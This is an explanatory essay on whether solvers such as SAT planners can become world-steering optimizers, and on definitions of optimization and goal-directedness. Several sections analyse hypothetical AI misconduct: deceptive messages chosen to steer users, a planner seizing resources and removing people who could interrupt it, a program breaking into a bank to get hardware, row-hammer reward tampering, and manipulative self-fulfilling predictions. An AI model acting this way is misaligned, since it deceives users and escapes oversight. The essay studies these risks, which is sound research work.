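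The reader later added a note to the reply, saying that it had treated the solver's environment as the world that contains the computer, which seemed to conflict with what Skalse had in mind. Skalse's post doesn't explain what the environment of a SAT solver would be, and the objection depends on that choice. Printing "open, move" hardly changes the world around the computer. But if the environment is the two rooms, and the answer goes straight to the robot's motors, the robot ends up in room B whether the search was clever or exhaustive.

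The brute-force example shows that a system can be good at solving formulas about the world without having any tendency to act on the world, so knowledge alone doesn't make something a steering system. The example doesn't show what happens when someone connects the solver's output to something that can act on the world.

In the comments on *Two senses of "optimizer"*, another reader asked Shah whether a powerful SAT solver that finds plans but doesn't execute them would still belong with the second kind. This was more or less the reader's own hope for safe advanced AI, with the dynamics of the world learned from data. Shah was unsure, but said that such a system felt more like the first kind, and that a solver that acts in the world now felt like both.

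This revision is sensible, but it gives up the original proposal. The planner that acts and the planner that only prints its answer may have the same formula, and therefore the same knowledge, but they differ in whether anything carries out the answer.

Shah's "both" needs a qualification, because a steering system has to be reliable. Suppose someone closes the door just after the robot opens it. A robot that follows the printed plan bumps into the door and stays in room A. If the system instead looks at the door after each step, writes a new formula for the current situation and reruns the solver, it gets "open, move" a second time and still reaches room B. Both systems use the same solver, but the second steers much better because it keeps correcting the description it gives the solver.

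Explicit knowledge isn't necessary for steering either. The table-based learner in the corridor heads for its reward, though no entry in its table records where a step leads. Another reader similarly told Shah that a system may have stumbled on an effective strategy for dealing with its environment without a good model of it.

Another suggestion in the same discussion was that an optimizer is of the second kind if it *cares* about the environment. The commenter thought knowing and caring might be equivalent in some sense, but wasn't satisfied with either criterion. The two-room formula shows that they aren't equivalent, at least for planners that choose their output by search. Eighteen of its clauses describe the rooms and one, B2, sets the goal. Without B2, the formula has five solutions, one for each pair of actions that is possible from a closed door. Only one of the five takes the robot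 to room B, and the solver may return any of them. With B2 alone, there are 512 solutions, including one in which the robot waits twice, because nothing connects its actions to where it ends up. Such a planner can therefore have knowledge without a goal, but a goal is no use without some knowledge of how to achieve it.

Caring comes closer than knowing to what worries people about steering systems, because the goal clause determines where the robot would go. Replacing B2 with "not B2" makes every solution keep the robot in room A, although the description of the rooms is unchanged. But caring has the same two weaknesses as knowing. A planner whose plans are never carried out has a goal about the rooms but no effect on them. And the solver treats B2, an outcome the robot should bring about, the same way as "not D0", a fact about the past that no action can alter. Both are clauses with a single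 condition, and the person who wrote the formula made B2 the goal.

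## From answer to action: can a solver come to steer the world?

The printed plan "open, move" changes the two rooms only if a person or a machine carries it out. This is the most obvious way for a solver to affect the world, though it is less simple than it looks. A running solver also has physical side effects, such as warming the air around the computer. And an advanced solver might choose how to run its own search, in which case getting a faster computer could be one of its options. Arguments that a solver might start steering the world without anyone intending it rest mostly on side effects and on solvers managing their own search.

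### When something carries out the answer

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI safety researchers were neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the argument at length. Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would do best on some measure, but the tool then displays the result, while the agent executes it. Karnofsky thought that programmers can separate these steps in most or all modern software, so they can choose to display the answer without acting on it.

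Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that displaying an answer is harder than it sounds. People may be unable to follow a plan that no human could have devised, so the program has to choose how to explain it. If it chooses by predicting what each explanation would lead the user to believe, it is selecting its output for its effect on a person.

The reading group's notes show how much a program's behavior depends on what it scores. Suppose a user wants paperclips. One program searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user carried it out. Another searches for a message that would lead to many paperclips if the user read it. The first program scores a plan for a thousand paperclips that the user would find appalling above an acceptable plan for a hundred. It prints the appalling plan, and the user refuses to carry it out. In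 the second search, a message proposing the appalling plan scores well only if it hides what is wrong with the plan. Both programs only print text, but the second search can favor deceptive messages. If the second program predicts the user's reactions well enough, it is a steering system that acts through the user.

A program can also score its outputs on something other than their effects. One example in the notes is a hypothetical tool that takes a user's plan and describes the likely consequences. It chooses from a huge number of possible descriptions based on accuracy, not on what the description will cause.

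People may still automate the last step, because waiting for a human is slow. Yudkowsky pointed out that a car changes its fuel mix without its driver's approval. Connecting a solver to an engine in this way can make the combination a steering system without changing the solver.

One reader of *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* argued that making solvers more useful pushes them toward steering. A program that looks for a cancer cure should also consider price, pain, side effects and public reaction. A model detailed enough to cover these might include the program itself, and predict that nobody will be cured if someone turns the program off five minutes too early. Skalse found it quite plausible that a system that produces plans would behave like a steering system, and saw no conflict with the distinction between solvers and steering systems. But the prediction about being turned off affects what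 the program does only if it scores its own behavior by whether patients recover. If it scores plans by whether they would work when carried out, staying switched on doesn't improve any plan's score.

### Every solver is a physical machine

Another reader rejected the distinction altogether. Mathematically, a SAT solver is an algorithm A that operates on variables V and constraints P, but what a computer runs is a physical process, which the reader called C(A), that operates on physical versions of V and P. We call this process a SAT solver only because we can match its states to the steps of A. It is matter that rearranges the matter it is in contact with until a solution appears, and the reader considered this a case of optimizing an environment.

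On this view, every solver is already a steering system, and it looks like only a solver because engineers use guardrails to confine it to a small part of the world. The reader thought a solver could get past these guardrails through unintended side effects or a gradual widening of its scope. The reader also thought that, since no guardrail is perfect, Bostrom and others were right to ignore the distinction between solvers and steering systems.

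Computation does physically affect the world outside the computer. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that when an AI thinks, electrons move through its transistors and its hard drive may spin, which exerts gravitational effects on outside objects. These objects may move by no more than the width of a neutron, but chaotic processes can magnify the change. Yudkowsky was criticizing a proposal to give an AI infinite negative utility for any effect on the world except through its answers. Every possible action would then score minus infinity, leaving the AI no basis for choosing among them.

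An AI can disturb things without steering them. Another reader of Skalse's post replied that a steering system must systematically bring about a certain state of its environment, and that a computer doesn't do this merely by causing changes as it runs. Suppose someone rigs a computer so that starting the solver causes a power surge and blows a fuse. The fuse blows no matter which formula the solver is working on. If an electrician then fits a stronger fuse, the solver doesn't adapt to blow that one too.

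Skalse had anticipated the objection and answered it with the example of the two computers that solve linear programs. Both are physical objects that change their own internal state, so the objection applies equally to both, but only one of them acts against a person who tries to unplug it.

The brute-force machine from the discussion of Shah's proposal is another counterexample, since it can be an arbitrarily strong solver without steering anything outside its box. The objector answered that this was impossible because every solver is a steering system, but gave no new reason. The machine's proposer later added an exception for problems where checking a candidate could mean running a steering system. For instance, a search for a computer program with a certain property may execute each program it considers, and one of them might be a virus. The proposer also said that a box containing only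 a solver isn't necessarily safe.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a more precise test in *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* (2021). A step of a running program can have consequences within the intended algorithm, which would be the same if the computer were in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean, and consequences that pass through the outside world. The test is whether any step is more likely to happen because of its expected consequences of the second kind. A SAT solver warms the room, but it never picks a variable for that reason. The program doesn't have to predict the consequences explicitly. A robot that learns from rewards may repeat a movement it first made at random because the movement earned a reward, and Byrnes counts this as responding to the outside world.

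This test makes the embedded objection much weaker against ordinary solvers. The objection establishes that a solver always has a physical way to affect the world, but a steering system also needs something that selects steps for their effects there. Skalse agreed that the boundary can leak, and wanted people to examine how much it leaks in each case.

### Bostrom's planner and the missing step

Bostrom's passage in *Superintelligence* describes software that might select steps in this way. Skalse quotes it in full, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

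1. Software with sophisticated search methods may manage its own search. It plans which areas to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources.
2. It looks for a plan that meets an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding an acceptable solution in the time allowed.
3. While looking, it may come across an unorthodox plan, which begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating people who might interrupt.

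Bostrom concludes that such software may begin to seem less like a tool and more like an agent. Skalse objects that none of these steps explains how a program that organizes its own computation well comes to pursue goals in the world.

Suppose a SAT solver has an hour and three methods, whose chances of success it estimates at 50%, 60% and 70%. It compares them and chooses the third. Renting a thousand more processors might raise the probability to 95%, but that isn't on its list, and making the solver better at comparing the three methods would not add it to the list. To choose to rent processors, the solver would need a way to place the order, a way to estimate the result, and a criterion that counts success however it is achieved.

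Bostrom's software is closer to having all this than a SAT solver is. "What data to gather" may refer to something outside the computer. A program that can request any file on the internet has a way to affect other machines, even if its designers think of the requests as reading. The argument is therefore reasonable for software with broad access and a good model of its situation. Skalse read it as a general claim about what happens when a search becomes more sophisticated, and that claim fails.

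Skalse thought that parts of *Dreams of Friendliness* make the same jump, or at least leave it unclear which kind of optimizer Yudkowsky means. Yudkowsky argues there that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals "in order to decide how to think". His reason is that superhuman answers are a tiny target among everything a computer's memory could contain, so some powerful process has to aim for them. *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on question-answering systems, summarizes the argument as a claim about beliefs. Few possible beliefs are correct, so an intelligent system must have a method of selecting the correct ones, and more computing power would help it do so.

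But a SAT solver also hits a tiny target. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, it finds one assignment out of more than 10<sup>30</sup>. More computing power would help it too, yet it never does anything to get more. Yudkowsky's question-answerer also gathers information and rewrites its own code, and those abilities do more to make the argument plausible than the size of the target does.

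One reader suggested that people believe a solver can come to steer the world because evolution was running as usual until, suddenly, humans were on the moon. Skalse replied that evolution selects organisms for how well they act on their environment, not for how well they solve formal problems. Organisms were steering their environment long before any of them could do mathematics.

### Programs scored by the clock

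A reader of Skalse's post tried to supply the missing step with a program that searches for other programs. Given a problem, it predicts which program would produce the answer soonest and runs it. The reader imagined that the chosen program might send electricity through the computer in a pattern that emits radio waves, use them to reach a nearby wireless router, break into a bank account over the internet and order better hardware on which to calculate the answer. The program would then be steering the world to get the answer sooner, not to put the answer into effect.

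Suppose the calculation takes 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps and the computer performs a billion steps per second. An ordinary program needs almost a year. A program that spends an hour on the bank account, waits a week for a hundred computers of the same speed, and then divides the work among them has the answer in less than eleven days. If the search scores programs by real elapsed time, it ranks the second program far above the first.

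The reader also proposed a remedy, which is to score programs by a fixed formula for the resources they use, as computer scientists do when they analyze algorithms. If the formula counts steps, the program with the bank account scores worse than its rival, because it performs the same 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps plus those needed for the theft. Finishing sooner doesn't improve its score, because the formula doesn't include elapsed time. The drawback is that step counts miss real differences in speed, such as the time a processor spends waiting for memory, so people who want fast programs have a reason to prefer measuring elapsed time.

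Even with the clock, the search still has to find the program with the bank account. If it works by prediction, it needs a world model that covers its own circuits, the router, the bank and the delivery service. Skalse pointed out that a very intelligent system may contain a search algorithm that has no access to the system's overall world model. The reader answered that the program it selects could build its own model, using the hardware as a crude sensor. But something still has to select a program with that ability.

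If the search instead runs each candidate and times it, it needs no world model. But it would be very unlikely to reach the bank account by accident. A program that gets only as far as the router is slower than one that ignores the router, so partial progress doesn't improve a candidate's time.

Smaller exploits are easier to find, and Byrnes describes one in *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning*. Row-hammering means reading some memory cells so rapidly that the contents of neighboring cells change. A learning program might stumble on a way to use this to alter the stored answers it is supposed to match. Training that makes small changes and measures the resulting score would keep and improve the trick. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates from the intended operations how each setting affects the score. The physical trick isn't among those operations,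 so backpropagation is as likely to drop it as to keep it. Byrnes considers this an improvement but not a complete solution. A cost formula gives similar protection, because it also scores the intended algorithm instead of the physical run.

### A predictor that affects its own data

Byrnes had earlier offered Skalse another possible example of a solver that becomes a steering system, from *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019). A self-supervised learner trains by guessing hidden parts of its data, as a language model guesses the next word. If the data is a fixed collection of files, this is purely a solver's task. Byrnes asked what happens when the learner's guesses can affect the data it receives later.

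Someone might arrange this on purpose. In Byrnes's example, people ask the system to name a promising material for solar cells and then feed it journal articles about that material. Suppose articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear. A system that looks ahead might compare each answer together with the article that would follow it, and choose hematite because that article would be easier to predict.

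For example, suppose the system thinks that pyrite has a 60% chance of being the right word and hematite 40%. Confusing text is hard to predict, so it gives the most likely pyrite article a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the most likely hematite article 1 in 100. The most likely pyrite story then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006, and the most likely hematite story 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. If the system picks the most likely story, it answers "hematite".

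A commenter pointed out that this reasoning is mistaken. There are many possible articles about pyrite, and their probabilities add up to the original 60%. A system that draws its answer at random from the whole distribution would say "pyrite" 60% of the time, however confusing the articles are. Byrnes accepted this but thought a system built on rules of thumb might make the mistake anyway, as people often do.

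The interaction could also be accidental. Byrnes imagined a system that outputs a plea for help, claiming that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer horribly unless someone feeds it zeros. The plea is a poor prediction of how any document continues, but if someone complies, the zeros that follow are very easy to predict.

The same commenter replied that gradient descent wouldn't teach this. Training corrects each guess toward the word that actually came next, so a plea in the middle of a news report counts as an error, and the easy zeros later don't make up for it. Byrnes, who had labeled the original post "brainstorming", answered that training could lead to the plea indirectly. It would reward useful habits, such as looking for patterns everywhere, including in the system's own processing, and guessing the wider context before the next word. A system with these habits and enough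 knowledge of the world might work out that it was an AI whose outputs had effects, and then take those effects into account. The commenter granted that this could be a problem in principle but said that it did not seem to occur in the systems of the time.

By 2021 Byrnes was much less worried about this mechanism. *Thoughts on Safety in Predictive Learning* treats it as one more reasoning error, which would probably fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking. It also points out that most predictive training concerns things that have already happened. The text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already been written, so the model's guesses about the next word could not change it. Training on forecasts of future events lacks this protection, because a forecast that makes itself come true gets a perfect score.

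Byrnes then gives an example in which a predictor drifts toward self-fulfilling forecasts without any knowledge of itself. People secretly watch its expectations about stock prices. When it keeps expecting a price to rise, they decide the stock is undervalued and buy it, which pushes the price up. When it keeps expecting a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. Forecasts of a rise therefore tend to come true, while forecasts of a fall often fail, so ordinary error correction teaches the predictor to stop forecasting falls. Together, the predictor and the traders push prices up without aiming to.

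One of Byrnes's remedies is to tell the predictor what people do with its forecasts, so that it can learn that their buying caused the rise. Self-knowledge is the cure here, whereas in the 2019 examples it was part of the danger. The mechanisms differ in what they require:

| Mechanism | Feedback | Self-knowledge | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's planner | Success counts, however it comes about | Must predict how computers and people affect its search | Actions outside the computer |
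| Program search scored by the clock | Real elapsed time | Needed to predict the fastest program, but not to time each one | Programs that can affect hardware or a network |
| Program search scored by a formula | Steps in the intended algorithm | Makes no difference to the score | The same programs, but outside help earns nothing |
| Byrnes's 2019 predictor | Its outputs can change its later data | Must believe that they do | Answers judged along with what would follow them |
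| Stock predictor | Traders' purchases change the prices it learns from | None | Ordinary forecasts |

Most of Byrnes's 2019 remedies target the feedback. Engineers could settle all the training data in advance, reset the system to an earlier state after each answer, or train it in a sealed bunker. The first two keep the system from learning by experience that its outputs matter, but it could still infer this from what it has read about AI, and Byrnes saw no good way to prevent that. The bunker makes the inference harmless during training, but people would eventually take the system out to use it and would need to check that it had left no manipulative traps in its world model.

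## Judging an optimizer by its effects

Some definitions of optimization depend only on what a system brings about, not on whether it searches, follows a table or rolls downhill. These definitions could apply even to Byrnes's stock predictor and its traders.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures an optimizer by how small a target it hits. The calculation needs a space of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by the optimizer's preferences. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one and divides by the total:

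optimization power = −log<sub>2</sub>(share of outcomes at least as good as the result)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. An outcome that is barely in the best half scores 1 bit, one barely in the best quarter scores 2, and one barely in the best millionth scores about 20.

The two-room robot, which has to open a door and then move through it, can get very different scores depending on what one counts:

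| What happens | Possibilities | At least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver finds the solution | 1,024 assignments | 1 | 10 |
| The robot carries out the plan | 9 action sequences | 1 | 3.17 |
| The same, counting only final states of the rooms | 4 states | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody carries out the plan | 9 action sequences | 9 | 0 |
| The robot carries out the plan, but the door is locked | 9 action sequences | 9 | 0 |

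Most of the 1,024 assignments describe impossible histories, such as one in which the robot passes through a closed door. The robot has three choices at each of two steps, so there are only nine sequences. Just one of them, "open, move", gets it to room B.

If the robot never carries out the plan, it stays in room A, and all nine sequences do at least as well as that. The result is the same if the real door is locked and the person who wrote the formula didn't know. The solver scores 10 bits in both cases, because its task was to satisfy the formula.

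Someone therefore has to choose the space, and that choice can affect the score more than anything the system does. Suppose the formula also had three variables meaning "the door is closed", one for each moment, with clauses that make them the opposites of D0, D1 and D2. The problem would be the same, but the solver would score 13 bits.

Giving the robot a third step changes the two scores in opposite directions. The formula then has 14 variables and six solutions, so the solver's score rises to 11.4 bits. But seven of the 27 action sequences now end in room B, so the plan's score falls to 1.95. (The seventh is to bump into the closed door, open it and then move, which the formula doesn't allow.)

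*How to measure optimisation power* similarly objects that it is unclear what a million random tries would consist of. For the robot, a random try could mean flipping a coin for each variable or picking a random sequence of actions. Random action sequences are better for judging whether the robot steers, because they are what the robot could have done.

Bits measure the result of a search regardless of how much work it took. On the two-room formula, brute force may test hundreds of assignments, while a clause-learning solver deduces the answer without guessing, yet both score 10 bits. Some of Yudkowsky's readers wanted the difficulty of the search or the number of trials to count. Yudkowsky replied to one of them that effort depends on the searcher, since a problem that one mind can solve with a short program may be too hard for another.

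### Better than if it were absent

Outcomes can also be compared with baselines other than chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares them with a default, which can be what happens if nobody acts or what follows from some standard action. More generally, one could say that a system optimizes something to the extent that it does much better than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly.

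Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples. The first is a bottle cap, an example Hubinger and colleagues later borrowed. It passes this test because water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one.

Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's account excludes the bottle cap, because under that account something counts as an optimizer only if there is no better description of it. If a coin always comes up heads, saying that it wants to adds nothing. Similarly, the cap is easy to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape. But Filan was uncomfortable with this rule, because anyone with a program's source code can mechanically predict what it does, and some programs are surely optimizers.

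Filan's second example is a liver, which is much harder to describe. Its owner would die without it and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the owner's bank balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing the bank balance.

One reader suggested that the cap and the liver are "downstream" from real optimizers, namely the cap's designer and evolution. Filan replied that, by this standard, the earth's crust might be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so it would be better described as a health optimizer.

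The test can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* (2024), Filan imagines being a good Go player who is trying to win, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them. If Filan vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and be more likely to win. Filan's presence therefore makes their side less likely to win, but Filan is clearly not optimizing to lose.

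Filan concluded in a 2018 post that a good definition of an optimizer should depend on the algorithm's internal details. People could then recognize an optimizer before running it, which is useful if running it might be dangerous. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that nobody had produced such a definition, to Filan's knowledge.

### Basins and perturbations

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, and does so even when disturbed along the way. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, so Flint doesn't need to identify which part is the optimizer.

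Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with the guess x = 1 and adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x, so the first step takes x from 1 to 1.004. If someone uses a debugger to change x to 1.9 while the program runs, later steps bring it back down and the final answer is the same. In most programs, changing a variable this way has no effect, causes a crash or produces a wrong answer.

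The program doesn't recover from every number written into x, although Flint says it does. Changing x to −1 leads to −1.414, the other number whose square is 2. Changing it to 100 makes every correction overshoot by more than the last, so x never settles. The basin for the positive root does include every number between 0 and 15. Flint accepts that all basins have an edge, and says that a system that crosses the edge of its basin "dies".

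A growing tree also meets the definition. It tends toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or a stump, and cutting off a branch changes its final shape but not this tendency. Billiard balls in motion don't meet it, because moving one of them changes where they come to rest. A satellite doesn't meet it either, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways:

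- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley after a push, but a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier.
- **Duality** is how far one can separate what does the optimizing from what it acts on. A robot and the vase it is moving are easy to separate, but no part of a tree optimizes the rest. Even its DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cells, and every cell has a copy.
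- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot put the vase somewhere else. No tiny change would make a ball roll to a different place, and giving a tree a new leaf shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells.

A more robust system can have new weaknesses. The robot gets the ball past obstacles that gravity can't, but cutting one of its wires might disable it.

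By this definition, a capped bottle of water isn't an optimizing system. Flint takes the basin to be all the arrangements in which the water is inside, which is also the target set. If a water molecule gets out, it has no tendency to return.

One critic objected that the first reason depends on Flint's choice of basin, which could just as well include every position in a sealed room around the bottle. An ordinary cap would still fail, because it keeps outside molecules out. The critic also imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out, which would pass. The critic's approach is a better way to apply the definition, because the result depends on what the water does rather than on how someone draws the basin.

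The one-way cap would need a source of power, because the second law of thermodynamics rules out collecting the water without one. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) applies this limit to optimizing agents in general. An agent that makes one part of the world more orderly must compensate, for example by giving off waste heat.

Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver does the optimizing, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is a necessary part of that system. This is a reasonable answer for livers, but it doesn't give Filan a way to inspect a single component, such as a program, before anyone connects it to anything.

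### Tampering with a brute-force search

Flint doesn't discuss brute-force search, so this example is a new application of the definition. A program searches for the package formula's only solution, 010, by testing the eight assignments in order from 000 to 111. It uses a counter to keep its place, and someone changes the counter during the search.

Moving the counter back makes the program repeat a few tests, but it still reaches 010. Moving it past the only solution, say to 101, makes the program test 101, 110 and 111 and then wrongly report that the formula has no solution. Only three of the eight counter values lead to the right answer.

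Making the counter wrap around from 111 to 000 fixes the problem, because the program then finds 010 from any counter value. But the program then needs a new rule for giving up on a formula without solutions, such as stopping after eight tests, and someone could tamper with the count of tests too.

Both versions score 3 bits for finding one assignment in eight, and both search for assignments that meet an explicit criterion. Of the three definitions, only Flint's separates them, and it does so by degree, since even the first version recovers from some changes. A clause-learning solver also recovers from only some changes. It can recover if someone changes its guess about x1, but if someone adds the false clause "not x2" to its learned clauses, it wrongly reports that there is no solution.

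The target in all these cases is a state of the computer's memory. The wrap-around program can recover from any change to its counter and still have no effect on which packages anyone installs. A solver and a steering system can therefore both be optimizing systems by Flint's definition, but they differ in whether the target set includes anything outside the computer. The two-room robot becomes robust in this wider sense when it checks the door after every step and runs the solver again.

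### Programs that get there in one step

Another reader objected that Flint's definition excludes programs that solve an optimization problem in a single step. For example, a program that computes a quadratic's lowest point with −b/2a has no series of improving guesses to disturb, and if someone changes its answer afterward, nothing corrects it.

Flint replied that one-step methods are rare in practice, because most numerical software works by repeated correction. Even the quadratic formula requires a square root, which computers typically find by iteration. The reader answered that this iteration only finds the square root, which is a subproblem of finding the lowest point of the original expression.

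Someone else suggested that the one-step program does qualify, because the memory cell for its answer can start with any number and always ends with the right one. But then any program that prints a fixed number would qualify too. In his best reply, Flint conceded that his definition doesn't match the ordinary use of "optimization" and explained that it covers processes that keep pushing the world toward a target despite interference. Under that definition, the one-step program is a solver but not an optimizing system, which is a problem only if one word has to cover both.

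### Who chooses the target?

A satellite isn't an optimizing system if the target is its present orbit. But one critic noted that air resistance gradually brings satellites down, so a satellite does tend toward becoming burnt debris on the ground. If engineers add a rocket that corrects the orbit, the original orbit becomes a target and air resistance becomes a disturbance. Whether the satellite counts as an optimizing system therefore depends on the target and on what we include in the system.

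The definition is therefore relative to the choice of system, target and kinds of disturbance. It isn't arbitrary, because once someone has made those choices, whether the system reaches the target is a matter of fact.

A reviewer of Flint's essay was more concerned that the definition covers too much. Flint describes what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states toward which a system tends to move. The reviewer thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it from reaching the target. The reviewer also argued that an agent must be able to learn, so that it can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this requirement, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming.

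Dovetail accepts this consequence. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* says that attractors count as optimizers, but agents are the more interesting kind. The page also says that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition yet.

### Declaring the goal afterward

An observer who can choose any target could wait to see what happens and then call that the goal. Alex Altair's version of optimization power, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), faces this problem because it allows any ranking of states. The ranking doesn't have to be in anyone's mind, and the states needn't be equally likely.

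Altair's example ranks the outcomes of three coin flips by number of heads. Three heads scores 3 bits, while two heads scores 1 bit because half of all outcomes have at least two heads. Going from two heads to three therefore counts as 2 bits, and the reverse counts as −2. For systems that would move up the ranking anyway, *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) adds a measure called counterfactual optimization.

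Suppose the two-room robot waits twice. It scores 0 bits for getting to room B. But if someone declares afterward that the goal was "wait, wait", only one of the nine possible sequences meets that goal, and the robot scores 3.17 bits for it, as much as it would have scored for getting to room B.

Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) answers with a comparison from probability theory. A fair coin produces 20 heads in a row about once in a million tries, which is also how often it produces any other particular sequence of 20. Yet only the heads make people suspicious, and Bayes' theorem explains why. With illustrative numbers, the reasoning goes like this:

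1. Suppose one coin in a thousand always lands heads. After 20 heads, such a coin is about a thousand times more likely than a fair one, because it was certain to give that result.
2. A coin rigged to produce one particular jumbled sequence would explain that sequence equally well. But there are more than a million sequences to choose from. Even if one coin in a thousand is rigged for some sequence, fewer than one in a billion are rigged for that one.
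3. After a jumbled sequence, the fair coin is therefore still about a thousand times more likely.

Altair suggests assigning higher prior probabilities to explanations that shorter computer programs can express. Coin flips that match the binary digits of pi would then be suspicious too, even though they look random. Similarly, a supposed goal is credible only if it is much simpler to state than the behavior it explains. Yudkowsky proposed a similar rule in 2008, that describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens.

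This answer works well when there is enough evidence. One run of the two-room robot saves at most 3.17 bits, which is fewer than it takes to state almost any goal. Ten successful runs save 31.7 bits, and the goal needs stating only once. But "it always opens and then moves" explains the ten runs just as well as a goal does. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to vary the situation, for example by closing the door again after the robot opens it. Altair also recommends checking whether a system keeps reaching its target in other environments, and looking inside it for sensors and an explicit criterion.

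### Measuring how well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a formula. A system is goal-directed toward an objective to the extent that "it is optimizing this objective" predicts what it does. Their main example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right, each with probability one half. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. They calculate its score in four steps:

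1. Choose a candidate objective, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each possible level of success, take the most random policy that achieves it. In this example, that gives a range of model mice that move toward the cheese with different probabilities.
3. Find the model mouse that best predicts the real one, and average the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to the real mouse's moves.
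4. Subtract the same average for a model that picks each direction with probability one half.

If the real mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does the same. Its average log probability is −0.50 and the random model's is −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. These figures use natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving that mouse's score a minus sign if the two cases need to be distinguished.

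A system provably scores zero for any objective it can't affect. A solver therefore scores zero for the robot's rooms if nobody carries out its plan, however good the plan is. A bottle cap also scores zero, because it has only one option.

The liver is still a problem. If it can only work or fail, the hypothesis that it is maximizing the bank balance perfectly predicts that it will work, so the liver gets the maximum score for that goal. Another theorem partly helps, by showing that if a system affects a distant target only through a nearer one, its score for the nearer target is at least as high. The liver is therefore at least as goal-directed toward health as toward money, provided it affects the bank balance only through health. This supports calling the liver a health optimizer, but it doesn't rule out calling it a bank balance optimizer.

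MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made the agent's actions more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still acted optimally, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization. Optimization power behaves the same way, since hitting a larger target counts for fewer bits. When they used a neural network to find the objective that best predicted the agent's behavior, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted this well.

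The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the objective of taking exactly those actions. That objective is another goal assigned after the fact, and MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving the system's own actions out of the objective. For this reason, they doubt that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would be very informative. A low score doesn't rule out goal-directedness, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody thought to measure.

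### Mice without cheese, and stones

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They first remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse looking for it can't be told apart from one wandering at random. They conclude that the definition, without further conditions, makes every agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. They then replace the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so its behavior is also trivially optimal.

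These cases are stronger objections to the verbal definition than to the formula. The formula subtracts the score of random behavior, so the mouse without cheese and the stone both get zero. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about objectives a system can't affect may deal with the stone. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviors there are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it means only that such a grid provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, which has to be tested in a grid with cheese.

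Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, one of the cheese's ingredients, or just to stop being hungry. These goals all predict the same moves until someone changes the experiment, and each new experiment still fails to distinguish some further goals. We can favor simpler goals, but which goals are simpler depends on the language we use to describe them.

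Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If both mice want the cheese and each watches the other, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Predicting either mouse means working out what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

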